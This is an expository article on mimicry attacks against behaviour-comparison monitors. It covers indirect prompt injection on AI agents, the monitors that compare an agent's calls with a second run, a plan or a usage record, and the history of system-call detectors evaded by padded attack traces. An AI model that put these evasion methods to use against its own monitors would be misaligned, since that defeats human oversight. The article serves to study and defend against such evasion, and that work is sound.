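# Mimicry attacks against behaviour-comparison monitors for AI agents

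## AI agents, injected instructions and monitors that compare behaviour

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a user's request in steps by calling tools, which are functions that read a file, send an email, move money or change a calendar. Agents read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, who can plant instructions in them to redirect the agent. One family of defences, behaviour-comparison monitors, tries to catch this by comparing an agent's actions with a second run of the same agent, an expected plan or a record of normal use. A mimicry attack is designed so that the behaviour a monitor observes looks normal to it. The name comes from research on intrusion detection, where behaviour comparison was applied to ordinary computer programs from 1996 and the first mimicry attacks appeared in 2002.

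### How an agent works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a task in which a banking agent has to pay the bill in a text file. The model cannot open the file itself, so it produces a tool call, which is a request to run one function with stated arguments. Here the function is the one that reads files, and the argument is the file's name. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result, the text of the bill, to everything the model has received so far. The model uses this longer text to produce a second call, to the function that sends money, with the account and the amount copied from the bill. The bank's confirmation comes back as another result.

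In *AttriGuard*'s formal account of this loop (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the agent takes another step whenever the model's output contains a tool call. If the output has no tool call, it is the answer to the user, and the agent stops. The sequence of calls and results is the agent's trajectory.

The user in this example never stated an account number or an amount. The model got both from the file, so it needed the result of the first call to make the second. An agent has to act on what it reads to pay the bill, and this exposes it to planted instructions.

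### Injected instructions

Suppose whoever wrote the bill added a sentence telling the agent to pay a further sum to another account. If the model acts on it, the user's money goes to the attacker, even though the attacker never wrote to the agent directly. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect it. An agent that has begun to carry out such instructions is called a hijacked agent.

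*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the user's request and any document it reads as one text and predicts what comes next. David C thought it quite possible that prompt injection would never be completely fixed. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise wrote that it is not a problem that can be solved once and then set aside.

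Attackers have so far made fairly crude use of indirect prompt injection on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. When the researchers tried injections on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models reading plain text. A scan Google published in April 2026 also found mainly pranks, experiments and attempts to influence search results, though detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither scan covered private inboxes or shared documents, where an attacker can choose a victim.

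The action that an injection produces is often ordinary. *INJECAGENT* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of 1,054 cases, uses actions such as transferring money, unlocking a front door, or booking a dentist appointment when the user had only asked about the dentist's reviews. In a case from *HARDE* (2026), a user asks an agent to upload files to a code repository, and text in a repository file leads the agent to propose inviting a new collaborator. Inviting a collaborator is a common action, and it is wrong here only because the user did not ask for it.

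A list of forbidden actions is little help here, because the banking agent must be able to make payments to pay the bill, and an attacker can exploit that ability. A list of approved payees works better. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) examines AgentDojo's own version of the poisoned bill and finds that such a list blocks the payment to the attacker because the attacker's account is not on it. The list would not stop an injection that pays an approved biller a second time.

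Some attacks need no extra tool call. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context* that an expected payment call can still send the money to the wrong account. Such attacks, which He and colleagues call data flow-based, use only the tools that the user's task already needs and change what goes into them. Debenedetti and colleagues report that in 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools required for the user's task are also sufficient for the attack.

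Whether an instruction is an injection depends on what the user asked for as well as its wording. Chang and colleagues imagine a document that tells the reader to send the completed report to a given address. The agent should not send the report if the user wants a summary, but it should if the user told it to carry out the document's instructions.

### Reading the text or comparing the behaviour

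Many defences examine incoming text. A text-reading monitor checks each tool result for wording that resembles an injection and stops the agent if it finds any. David C warned against the simplest version, which blocks known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase without limit. He and colleagues describe an injection that read like a routine workplace procedure, used none of the usual phrases and got past an existing detector. These monitors can also flag harmless text. When Google searched web pages for popular injection phrases, most hits were harmless, and many of those were research papers and security articles about injection.

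Some detectors are better than a phrase list, but they vary widely. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two on AgentDojo's harmless tasks. A small language model tuned to recognise injections flagged 61.86% of these tasks. GPT-4o, prompted to judge the same kind of text, flagged none, but the researchers estimated that it missed at least 21% of the injected cases.

A behaviour-comparison monitor examines the agent's tool call rather than the wording of the outside text. He and colleagues describe this as a move from what the text contains to why the agent took the action. Because the agent's own explanation is unreliable once an injection has hijacked it, the monitor needs something else to compare the action with.

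Some monitors compare an agent's behaviour with a second run of the same agent. Zhu and colleagues mask the user's request in the second run. If the agent makes the same payment call in both runs, the request probably did not cause it, because no user asked for a payment in the second. The comparison is meant to show how much the call depends on the user, which is the degree to which it would change or disappear if the user's request were different or absent. A method by He and colleagues instead keeps the request and weakens the influence of the outside text in the second run.

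Other monitors compare the call with an expected plan. In *ActGuard* (2026), the model lists at each step one to three tools it would plausibly use next. A call to any other tool leads to a closer check of where the call came from, not an immediate refusal.

The remaining option is to compare an agent's behaviour with a record of normal use. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a monitor that uses logs of tool calls, including their inputs, outputs and order, and needs no access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. It checks new trajectories against templates learned from earlier ones. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that this approach requires a set of labelled templates for every scenario.

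Monitors also differ in when they can act. A monitor that controls the running agent can pause it, replay it or veto its next call. A monitor that only reads finished logs works with any agent that keeps logs, but it cannot block an action before the agent carries it out. *DriftNet* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own detector.

Each monitor checks for a sign that hijacked behaviour usually shows: the call reappears when the request is masked, falls outside the plan, or departs from the record. If hijacked behaviour must show that sign, knowing how the monitor works doesn't help an attacker. If it only tends to, the monitor catches attackers who haven't accounted for it, and its success rate against today's attacks is a poor guide to how well it will work once they do. The second payment to an approved biller suggests that monitors may differ in this respect, because it uses a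 tool that any plan for paying bills would contain.

### Measuring a monitor

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A useless defence can still have a low attack success rate. Zhu and colleagues tested a filter that has the model choose its permitted tools before the task begins. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, the attack success rate was 0%, because the filter had removed nearly all the tools. Benign utility, the share of user tasks an agent completes when no attack is present, was about 4% with the filter and 58% without it.

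A weak agent can also look secure, because models that often fail at the user's task often fail at the attacker's too. Among the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024, GPT-4o had a benign utility of 69% and 48% of attacks on it succeeded, while Cohere's Command R+ had a benign utility of 25% and about 1% of attacks succeeded. A failed attack can still do harm. One AgentDojo attack asks the agent to book an expensive hotel and to email the user's personal details. The attack never succeeded against GPT-4o, but the agent often did one of the two.

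The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. The 61.86% above corresponds to 60 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. Even a far lower rate can be a burden where attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found injections at roughly one in 100,000 of the addresses they scanned. If an agent read those pages at random and its monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages, the monitor would raise about a thousand false alarms for every injected page. Agents do not read at random, and the agent of a user targeted by an attacker is much more likely to meet an injection. Still, a benchmark in which most cases contain an attack does not show how far false alarms can outnumber attacks when attacks are rare.

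All these rates depend on the attacks in the test, which can be a fixed set of known attacks (a static test) or attacks adjusted to the particular defence (an adaptive test). Debenedetti and colleagues argued for adaptive tests because it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack but is still not robust. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output). Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

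How much an adaptive attacker should be assumed to know is debatable. He and colleagues assume full knowledge of the defence, the user's task and the agent's inputs and outputs, though they consider such an attacker unlikely in practice. Nasr and colleagues follow the older convention in security research, which assumes that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, so that the test measures the defence rather than the attacker's ignorance. A strong attacker is the right choice for testing whether hijacked behaviour must leave a detectable sign, because a single success shows that the sign is avoidable. A failed attack is weaker evidence, since a better attack may exist.

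### AgentDojo

Most of the figures in the following sections come from AgentDojo. It simulates four kinds of agent, each with its own tools and invented emails, transactions or bookings. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote user tasks and attacker goals for each agent, then paired every task with every goal for the same agent.

| Kind of agent | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|
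| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, car hire) | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The tester writes the injected text, which appears where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in the body of an email or in a file. After each run, a short program inspects the simulated inbox or bank account to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The designers avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

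AgentDojo was also designed as a framework to which others could add new attacks. It has grown to over 900 pairs of tasks and goals, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). But if a researcher runs only the attack wordings that come with it, the test is static.

AgentDojo's tasks have limits too. *StepGuard* (2026) also uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and in some of them the outside text contains instructions that the agent should follow. These tasks are hard for any monitor that treats following a document's instructions as a sign of attack. Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and found that most consist of a single visible instruction in plain language that takes effect immediately. When they altered 40 of AgentDojo's workspace cases to cover other types, some attacks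 that had failed in their original form succeeded.

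## System-call detectors and the first mimicry attacks, 1996 to 2002

Most early intrusion detectors built profiles of users and raised an alarm when someone behaved unusually. In the mid-1990s, a group at the University of New Mexico led by Stephanie Forrest began to build profiles of programs instead. The group borrowed the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own molecules from foreign ones, even those it has not encountered before. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) proposed that a program's requests to the operating system could define "self" in a similar way.

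### Recording a program's normal behaviour

A program must go through the operating system to open a file, send data over a network or start another program. Each request it makes is a system call, and the sequence of these calls is the program's trace. Forrest and colleagues monitored system calls because a running program does its damage through them. They concentrated on privileged programs, such as mail servers, which have an administrator's powers but a fairly narrow job.

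A long trace is unlikely to repeat exactly, but short stretches of it do repeat because the calls sit at fixed places in the program's code. In the learning stage, the detector slides a short window along traces of normal use, one call at a time, and records the patterns inside. In the monitoring stage, it slides the same window along new traces and counts mismatches, which are patterns missing from the record. Nobody has to describe the program's proper behaviour or any attack in advance. The group wanted to see how far a simple assumption would go, so the detector ignores the timing of the calls and their arguments, such as the name of the file to open.

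For each call, the 1996 version of the record listed which calls came one place later, two places later and so on to the end of the window. The group tried windows of five, six and eleven calls. Later accounts often describe the record as a list of every run of six consecutive calls, but a record of pairs is looser because it accepts some runs that never occurred. Suppose the program has produced the runs a-d-c, a-b-d and e-b-c. In the first, c comes two places after a. In the second, b comes directly after a, and in the third, c comes directly after b. The record therefore contains every pair in a-b-c at the right distance, and the detector accepts that run although the program never produced it.

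Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, switched to complete runs of ten calls. Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter (1999), in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, called this method stide, short for sequence time-delay embedding, and tested it with runs of six and ten calls. Stide counts any run that is not in the record as a mismatch.

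Inoue and Somayaji (2007) later measured the drawback of this switch in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*. They trained both versions on the same traces of an internet name server with a window of six calls. The record of complete runs accepted 958 different runs, while the record of pairs accepted about 9.4 million. On 12 further days of normal use, complete runs produced 106 false alarms and pairs produced three. However, Inoue and Somayaji acknowledged that the record of pairs also gives an attacker more normal-looking behaviour to imitate.

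### From raising alarms to slowing programs

A single mismatch may only mean that the learning stage missed something harmless. The attacks the New Mexico group studied produced mismatches in bursts, so stide counts the mismatches among the last 20 runs and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest (2000) built a detector that could also respond to a suspected attack by delaying system calls. They called it pH, short for process homeostasis, after the way a living body makes small corrections to keep its internal state stable. They thought it infeasible to eliminate false alarms, because computers keep producing new kinds of legitimate activity, so they chose a response that would do little harm when the alarm was false. A short delay is a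 minor annoyance to a user, but a long one can make a program or its network connection time out.

The pH system runs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and checks every system call before the kernel carries it out. It went back to recording pairs, because they are fast to check, and it used a window of six. It keeps a count *n* of how many of the program's last 128 calls were anomalous, meaning that they completed a pair missing from the record. While *n* is above zero, pH delays every call the program makes, including the normal ones, by

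delay = *f* × 2ⁿ,

where *f* is a factor that the administrator sets. With the factor of four that Somayaji and Forrest used, and time in hundredths of a second, one recent anomaly delays each call by 0.08 seconds and four delay it by 0.64 seconds. Ten would delay it by about 41 seconds. The delays shrink again as the anomalies drop out of the last 128 calls.

They tried pH on three attacks. The first used a back door in a remote-login program, and the delays slowed the attacker's connection but didn't prevent it. The second exploited a programming error in the same program, and the attacker obtained an administrator's command line, though a slow one. A stricter setting, which stops an anomalous program from launching another program, blocked both attacks. That setting had no effect on the third attack, which went through the mail server, but the delays in that attack grew to at least two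 hours. pH slowed the machine only modestly, and compiling a kernel, which is a demanding task, took about 4% longer.

Somayaji and Forrest also noted that any user of the machine could read pH's records of normal behaviour, and that an attacker could use them to design an attack that was harder to detect.

### Why the early results looked good

The method could work only if normal behaviour was limited and attacks fell outside it. The evidence for the first condition was strong. Forrest and colleagues ran the mail server sendmail on 112 artificial messages, chosen to exercise as many of its normal functions as possible. The traces contained more than 1.5 million calls, but few new patterns appeared after about 3,000 calls. The finished record held around 1,500 pairs and covered, by the group's estimate, about 0.00005% of the patterns that the operating system's calls could form. Other common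 programs produced traces quite different from sendmail's record.

In the 1996 study, with a window of six system calls, successful attacks mismatched on 0.3% to 4.2% of comparisons, and normal sendmail use mismatched on none. Two years later, Hofmeyr and colleagues detected every attack they tried, including failed attempts, as well as an error in which mail servers forward a message to each other in a loop. Warrender and colleagues then compared stide with more elaborate statistical models on a wider range of programs. At a suitable threshold, stide detected 96.9% of attacks on average and missed two traces, both from a doctored login program. Hidden Markov models, which estimate the probability of each call from an unobserved internal state, matched that average, but training one on the largest data set took about two months, compared with a few hours for stide.

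Some of this success came from how the researchers set up the tests. The first two studies were guaranteed to report no false alarms, because the group had added every new pattern from artificial normal use to the record. When Warrender and colleagues used traces from working computers, false alarm rates differed between programs by orders of magnitude. The researchers also scored attacks generously. One attack on a printing program consisted of 1,001 print jobs, and an anomaly in any one counted as a detection.

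A larger problem was the choice of attacks. Warrender and colleagues took theirs from public internet advisories, and the 1996 study used published attack scripts. The people who wrote these attacks wanted to break into a mail server or a printing program and had no reason to care about the order of system calls. These static tests showed that attacks written without the detector in mind usually registered as abnormal.

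Forrest and colleagues claimed only partial protection. They expected to miss intruders who used another person's account, and attacks that exploit a brief timing gap while the privileged program itself behaves normally. But they were optimistic that breaking into a program would disturb its system calls. They argued that an intruder's own code would probably make unfamiliar sequences of calls, and that a successful intruder would very likely need to start a new process, which the detector should notice.

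### The condition for a mimicry attack

In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), David Wagner and Paolo Soto of the University of California, Berkeley, asked what would happen if an intruder chose system-call sequences to evade the detector. They took the name "mimicry" from the immune-system analogy, in which the detector accepts a successful mimic as "self".

Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works, since the code of any widely used detector will leak. They also assumed that the attacker knows most of the record of normal behaviour. Two machines with the same software and settings should have similar records, so an attacker could collect records from several such machines and rely only on the behaviour those records share. The New Mexico group had instead hoped that differences between sites would make each record unique and keep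 an attack that worked at one site from working everywhere. Neither group's paper measured how much records differ in practice.

The last assumption is that the attacker can take control of the program without making a system call. Many break-ins of the time did this by feeding the program input that overwrote part of its memory and diverted execution to the attacker's code. A detector that observes only system calls therefore has nothing to compare until the attacker starts to use the program.

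With these assumptions, Wagner and Soto could state exactly when mimicry is possible. Let Σ be the set of system calls and Σ* the set of all finite sequences of them. Two subsets of Σ* matter:

- *A* is the set of traces that the detector accepts without an alarm.
- *M* is the set of traces that achieve the attacker's goal.

A trace in both sets does the harm without raising an alarm, so a mimicry attack is possible if and only if *A* ∩ *M* is not empty.

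The condition nearly restates the definition of a mimicry attack, but it changes what a tester has to do. Trying known attacks one at a time checks only whether a few members of *M* are in *A*, while the condition covers all of *M* at once. If the intersection is empty, every attack in *M* must raise an alarm, however well its designer knows the detector.

Both sets are usually infinite, so nobody can compare them by listing their members. Wagner and Soto described each one as a finite automaton, a machine that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For Stide, the state is the previous five calls, because it needs only those to check whether the next call completes a run of six in the record. Each run in the record gives one permitted move, from the state made of its first five calls to the state made of its last five. Any other call leads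 to an alarm state, which the automaton never leaves. The automaton starts in the state made of the last five calls before the attacker took control of the program, and *A* is the set of sequences that never reach the alarm state from there.

The automaton for *M* keeps track of progress. If the attack needs calls *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on up to *m*ₙ in that order, the state is the number of them already made. Other calls that do not affect the attack leave this number where it is. Writing *N* for the set of such harmless calls and *N** for any number of them in a row, *M* contains every sequence of the form

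*N** *m*₁ *N** *m*₂ *N** … *N** *m*ₙ *N**.

To find out whether the sets overlap, a program runs both automata side by side on the same calls and tracks their combined state, which consists of one state from each. It starts from the initial combined state, follows every permitted call and records the combined states it has visited. If it reaches one in which the attack is complete and the detector has raised no alarm, the path it took is a mimicry attack. If it runs out of new states first, no such attack exists. The search always ends because the number of combined states is finite. In Wagner and Soto's cases, *A* had a few thousand states and *M* about half a dozen, which gives a few tens of thousands of combinations, and the search took less than a second.

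The method still works if the detector tolerates a few mismatches. The state must then also record the number of mismatches so far, which makes the automaton several times larger. If the detector instead uses a rule about how many of the last 20 runs were mismatches, the state must record which ones were, and by Wagner and Soto's count this multiplies the number of states by 60,460. The search remains finite but takes much more computation.

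### A worked example

Suppose a program uses four system calls, a, b, c and d, and normally repeats the sequence a b c a b d until it exits. A detector with a window of three calls records six sequences: abc, bca, cab, abd, bda and dab.

An attacker takes control just after the program has called a and then b. The attack needs to call c and, later, d. If the attacker makes these two calls back to back, the trace is a b c d. The sequence b c d is not in the record, so the detector registers a mismatch.

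Now suppose that extra calls to a and b do not affect the attack. *M* then contains every trace with one c and one later d, and with any number of a's and b's before, between and after them. One member of *M* is c a b d:

| Attacker's call | Run of three it completes | In the record? | Last two calls | Progress of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | a b | nothing done |
| c | abc | yes | b c | c done |
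| a | bca | yes | c a | c done |
| b | cab | yes | a b | c done |
| d | abd | yes | b d | c and d done |

Every run is in the record, so *A* ∩ *M* is not empty. With a window of three, the detector's state is the last two calls, and only five such pairs occur in normal use: ab, bc, ca, bd and da. The attack has three stages, so the search that finds this trace visits at most 15 combined states, apart from alarms.

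Padding cannot hide every attack. If the attacker needs a fifth call, e, which the program never makes in normal use, any run containing e is a mismatch whatever calls surround it, and *A* ∩ *M* is empty. The attacker then has to do without e. If a call to d would work instead, *M* gains new members, once again including c a b d.

The window also lets through behaviour that the program could never produce. In normal use, the program never calls c twice without a d in between. Yet after the calls a b, the detector accepts c a b c, because the runs this completes (abc, bca, cab and abc again) are all in the record. Wagner and Soto pointed out that an attacker can use such impossible traces as freely as real ones, since a trace only has to satisfy the detector.

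### What made the set of working attacks so large

Only two calls in the example were harmless. Wagner and Soto found that real system calls gave an attacker far more freedom, mostly because of what the detectors did not observe.

Nearly all detectors of the time ignored the arguments of system calls. A detector that records only the names of calls cannot distinguish opening a shared code library to read it from opening the system's password file to change it, because both are calls to open a file. An attacker can therefore open a sensitive file wherever the record allows the program to open a file.

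The detectors also ignored return values, which show whether a call succeeded. A request to open a file that does not exist fails and changes nothing, but the detector registers an ordinary open. An attacker can therefore make a call fail deliberately and use it as padding, even if its normal effect would interfere with the attack. Wagner and Soto found only six Linux calls that they could not reliably make harmless this way, and thought that an attacker could usually insert four of the six anyway. Other calls, such as a request for the program's own identification number, have no effect even when they succeed. The harmless set *N* thus included almost every system call.

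Finally, different calls can have the same effect. A program can read a file through the usual call or by having the operating system map the file into its memory. An attacker can also sometimes merge several consecutive calls into one, and can reorder some calls. Each of these changes adds members to *M*, and Wagner and Soto showed that a finite automaton can still represent the enlarged set.

Some harm requires no unusual system calls. Wagner and Soto gave the example of a compromised mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third email from the company's chief executive. The program reads and sends the same messages as before, and only their content differs. Wagner and Soto thought that a system-call detector could do little about this, but that such an attack could do only limited damage to the rest of the computer.

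### The test against pH

Wagner and Soto tested the theory on pH version 0.17, the only detector for which they could find working source code. They set it up to protect wuftpd, a server from which users download files, and trained it on hundreds of large downloads over two days. A server in everyday use would probably behave in more varied ways, which would make its record, and therefore *A*, larger.

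They picked a published attack on the server more or less at random and confirmed that pH detected the original version. The attack made 15 system calls and ended by giving the attacker an interactive command line with administrator privileges. One call could replace nine repeated ones, which left seven calls. They built *M* from those seven with any amount of padding between them, ran the search and found that *A* ∩ *M* was empty, which meant that no amount of padding could hide this attack.

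The search program helped Wagner and Soto find out why. No route through the record reached three of the seven calls without a mismatch, as with e in the example. One of the three was unnecessary. The other two were needed only to start the interactive command line, so they changed the attack's goal to adding a secret administrator account to the password file, which an intruder might value just as much. This needed eight calls, and the search found an accepted trace that padded them with more than a hundred others. With the search program already written, the work took a few hours.

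The trace produced no mismatches, although pH tolerates an occasional one, so no choice of threshold would have caught the attack. The delays would not have helped either, since pH slows a program only after an anomaly. The change of goal also undercut an expectation from 1996, when Forrest and colleagues thought it very likely that an intruder would have to start a new process. Getting an interactive command line is an obvious reason to start one, but an attacker who knows beforehand what to change on the machine does not need a command line.

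The first search correctly returned an empty result, which meant that pH would detect every version of the original attack that the two researchers had described. But this held only for their description of *M*, and the second search succeeded once they allowed a different way to benefit from the break-in. To show that *A* ∩ *M* is empty, a defender has to include in *M* everything that might satisfy an attacker, which is much harder to specify than a detector's behaviour.

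Wagner and Soto said their experiment showed that the risk of mimicry existed but gave too little data to say how large it was. It covered one attack, one server, one configuration of one operating system and one detector. They never turned the trace into a working attack or ran one against a machine protected by pH. Instead they checked the trace with stide, which found no mismatches with the record from the same training. Stide checks complete runs of calls, which is stricter than pH's check of pairs, so pH should accept the trace too. Wagner and Soto did not measure how much skill such an attack takes, how well attackers can predict the record on a machine they cannot access, or how many security holes give enough control to carry out a long padded sequence.

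Still, the accepted trace shows that an attack on this server could look normal to this detector. In 2002, it was not yet known how often real intruders would succeed this way.

### Window length and blind spots

The size of *A* depends on the window length. Hofmeyr and colleagues found by experiment that they could not detect one of their attacks with a window shorter than six, and that windows longer than six made little further difference. Other researchers adopted six, though for several years nobody could explain why it was the right length. Then a different group found that a window of two worked just as well on its own data.

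Kymie Tan and Roy Maxion of Carnegie Mellon University solved the puzzle in *Why 6?* (2002). Their explanation rests on the minimal foreign sequence, a sequence that never occurs in the normal data although every shorter sequence inside it does. In the worked example, c a b c is a minimal foreign sequence of length four, because it is missing from the normal data but c a b and a b c are both present. A window of three therefore misses it, and a window of four would catch it.

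Tan and Maxion tested the idea on artificial data to control exactly what was abnormal. They generated a million symbols of training data from an alphabet of eight, inserted minimal foreign sequences of lengths two to nine into clean test data, one at a time, and ran stide with every window length from two to 15. Stide detected every inserted sequence that fit within the window but gave no response to longer ones, even though they had never appeared in the training data. A second detector, which estimates how probable each symbol is after the ones before it, had no such blind spot on the same data. This was because Tan and Maxion had built the foreign sequences from pieces that were rare in normal use, and the second detector responds to rare events while stide does not.

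They then searched the 11 attack traces in the New Mexico group's sendmail data for minimal foreign sequences. In ten traces, the shortest had length two. The remaining trace, from an attack that abused an old mail alias called "decode", contained only one, of length six. The recommended window length of six came from that single trace. Without it, a window of two would have detected every attack, and if its foreign sequence had been longer, the recommended window would have been longer too.

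Tan and Maxion knew of no analysis that connected the foreign sequence in that trace to the attack. They allowed that the sequence may have been harmless and missed during the learning stage, in which case the field's best-known setting was based on a false alarm.

Their result leaves the defender without a safe way to choose the window length. The right length depends on the foreign sequences in attacks, which normal data do not contain, so a defender who has only normal data cannot work it out. A longer window shrinks the blind region, but it also raises more false alarms when the record of normal behaviour is incomplete, as it usually is. On the name server that Inoue and Somayaji studied, false alarms from complete runs rose from about nine a day with a window of six to 34 with a window of ten and 135 with a window of 16. Tan and Maxion suggested that too long a window would only add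 computing time and leave accuracy unaffected, which holds if the record of normal behaviour is complete.

An attacker can deliberately aim for the blind region. At the end of their paper, Tan and Maxion asked whether someone who knew the detector and its record could alter an attack so that its trace held only normal sequences, or only foreign ones longer than the window. Their preliminary results indicated that both were possible against detectors like stide. Tan, Killourhy and Maxion published the full study, *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, in October 2002, a month before the Berkeley paper. Wagner and Soto credited it with treating evasion much more thoroughly than any earlier work, and with compelling experiments in which attackers made a detector miss their attacks. The two groups worked independently and used different methods, so their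 agreement makes it unlikely that the Berkeley result was peculiar to one file server. However, both groups studied detectors descended from the same 1996 design.

### The advice to designers

Most of the 15 system calls in the attack on the file server served to break out of a restricted directory, a simple protection that administrators sometimes put around a server. The script made these calls whether or not the protection was there, and Wagner and Soto found the same instructions in many unrelated attacks. They concluded that once a weak protection is widespread enough, attackers routinely include a countermeasure to it. A detector open to mimicry could therefore work well until it became common enough for attackers to include mimicry routinely.

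Wagner and Soto urged designers to build in resistance to mimicry where possible, and each of their suggestions would make *A* or *M* smaller. A detector that observed which calls fail, and with what error, would make failed calls less useful as padding. One that checked arguments could distinguish a request for the password file from a request for a code library. The record of normal behaviour should also be as small and precise as possible, to leave an attacker fewer sequences to choose from, although the false alarms on the name server show that a precise record can flag normal behaviour. They tested none of these changes, but several were tried in the detectors of the following years, which observed more than the order of calls.

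They also wrote that every paper proposing a detector should include a detailed analysis of how an attacker might evade it, even if no design can rule evasion out. They asked designers to publish complete working versions of their systems. In 2002 they had wanted to examine several other detectors but could not, because no one had released the code.

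## Richer program models and paired programs, 2003 to 2025

Wagner and Soto's attack got past pH because pH checked only the names and order of system calls. Over the next two decades, researchers built detectors that also checked the arguments of each call, the place in the program it came from, or the route the program took to reach it. The aim was to shrink *A*, the set of traces that the detector accepts, until *A* ∩ *M* contained no useful attack. Other researchers compared a program with a second program that received the same input, instead of with a record of past behaviour.

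### Models of arguments

Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection* (2006), took the opposite approach to stide with a detector that examines the arguments of each call and ignores the order of calls. It uses four models to learn what arguments are normal for each program and type of call. Three of them measure the length of text such as file names, how evenly it uses different characters, and its structure. The fourth checks whether a value belongs to a small fixed set, since a web server, for example, may only ever switch to one user identity.

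The length model uses the mean μ and the variance σ² of the strings in the training data. For a new string whose length *l* is greater than μ, Chebyshev's inequality puts an upper limit on the probability of so large a deviation, whatever the distribution of lengths:

*p*(*l*) = σ² / (*l* − μ)².

If file names average 20 characters with a variance of 100, a name of 40 characters scores 0.25 and one of 520 characters scores 0.0004. The input attackers use to break into a program is often several hundred characters long, and padding it only lowers the score. A Bayesian network combines the four models' results into one probability that the call is anomalous, accounting for each model's reliability and the overlap between models. The detector raises an alarm when this probability exceeds 50%.

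Mutz and colleagues tested the detector on recordings from a 1999 evaluation at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. It caught all 25 buffer-overflow attacks and raised 39 false alarms in about 128,000 system calls. A sliding window like stide's missed three attacks and raised 208 false alarms. On the group's own mail server, the detector raised 15 false alarms in five days. It did not noticeably slow file downloads, but it increased processor load from 40% to 58% in an artificial test with about 3,000 system calls a second, some 15 times the rate of a busy file server.

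The group also ran the original version of the attack that Wagner and Soto had disguised, and the detector flagged 86 of its calls. The group argued that padding would not have hidden these calls, because the detector judges each one separately, but did not run the disguised version to test this.

The detector assumes that an attack shows up in the arguments of system calls and that these arguments differ substantially from normal ones. The second assumption is weaker. The structure model reduces "/etc/passwd" to the pattern slash, word, slash, word, which also fits many harmless files. This generalisation prevents an alarm every time a program opens a new file, but it leaves an attacker some normal-looking arguments to choose from. Mutz and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might imitate arguments as well as sequences, and suggested running their detector alongside one that checks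 sequences, so that an attack would have to satisfy both. They had also chosen what to model by studying known attacks, which makes the perfect score on 25 known attacks less surprising.

### Where a call comes from

When one function in a program calls another, the program stores the address where the first should resume. These return addresses form the call stack, which shows which functions are in progress. An intruder's injected code is not part of the original program, so its system calls should come with the wrong addresses. A detector that Sekar and others published in 2001 checked where in the program each system call came from, and one that Feng and others published in 2003 checked all the return addresses.

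Return addresses also help to rule out impossible traces of the kind that Wagner and Soto described. Suppose a program uses the same routine to write to files when it logs a visit and when it changes a password. A detector that records only that a call came from this routine cannot tell the two uses apart, so it will accept a trace that starts as a log entry and continues as a password change. The return addresses show which part of the program called the routine, so a detector that checks them can reject this trace.

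Gao, Reiter and Song (2004), in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, compared such detectors by three properties:

- the information read at each call, which could be its name alone, its name and place in the program, or these and all the return addresses;
- the unit of comparison, which could be a single call or a group of calls that always occur together;
- the number of previous units that the detector remembers.

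If the other properties stay fixed, reading more information or remembering more units can never add a trace to *A*. To see how much this helped, the researchers trained detectors on between four and nine million calls from each of four web and file server set-ups. They searched exhaustively for the shortest accepted trace that would add a secret administrator account, also the goal of Wagner and Soto's revised attack. For a web server confined to a restricted directory, a detector that checked return addresses accepted an attack of 28 calls when it remembered one call, but no such attack existed when it remembered two.

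Even where mimicry remained possible, the attacker had to supply false return addresses along with the calls. In some configurations these took up a few kilobytes, which may be more than the vulnerable part of memory can hold. Reading the return addresses made compiling a kernel just under 6% slower, and Gao and colleagues recommended that detectors always read them. Their comparison assumed that the training data contained all of a program's normal behaviour, and it measured the added time and storage but not false alarms.

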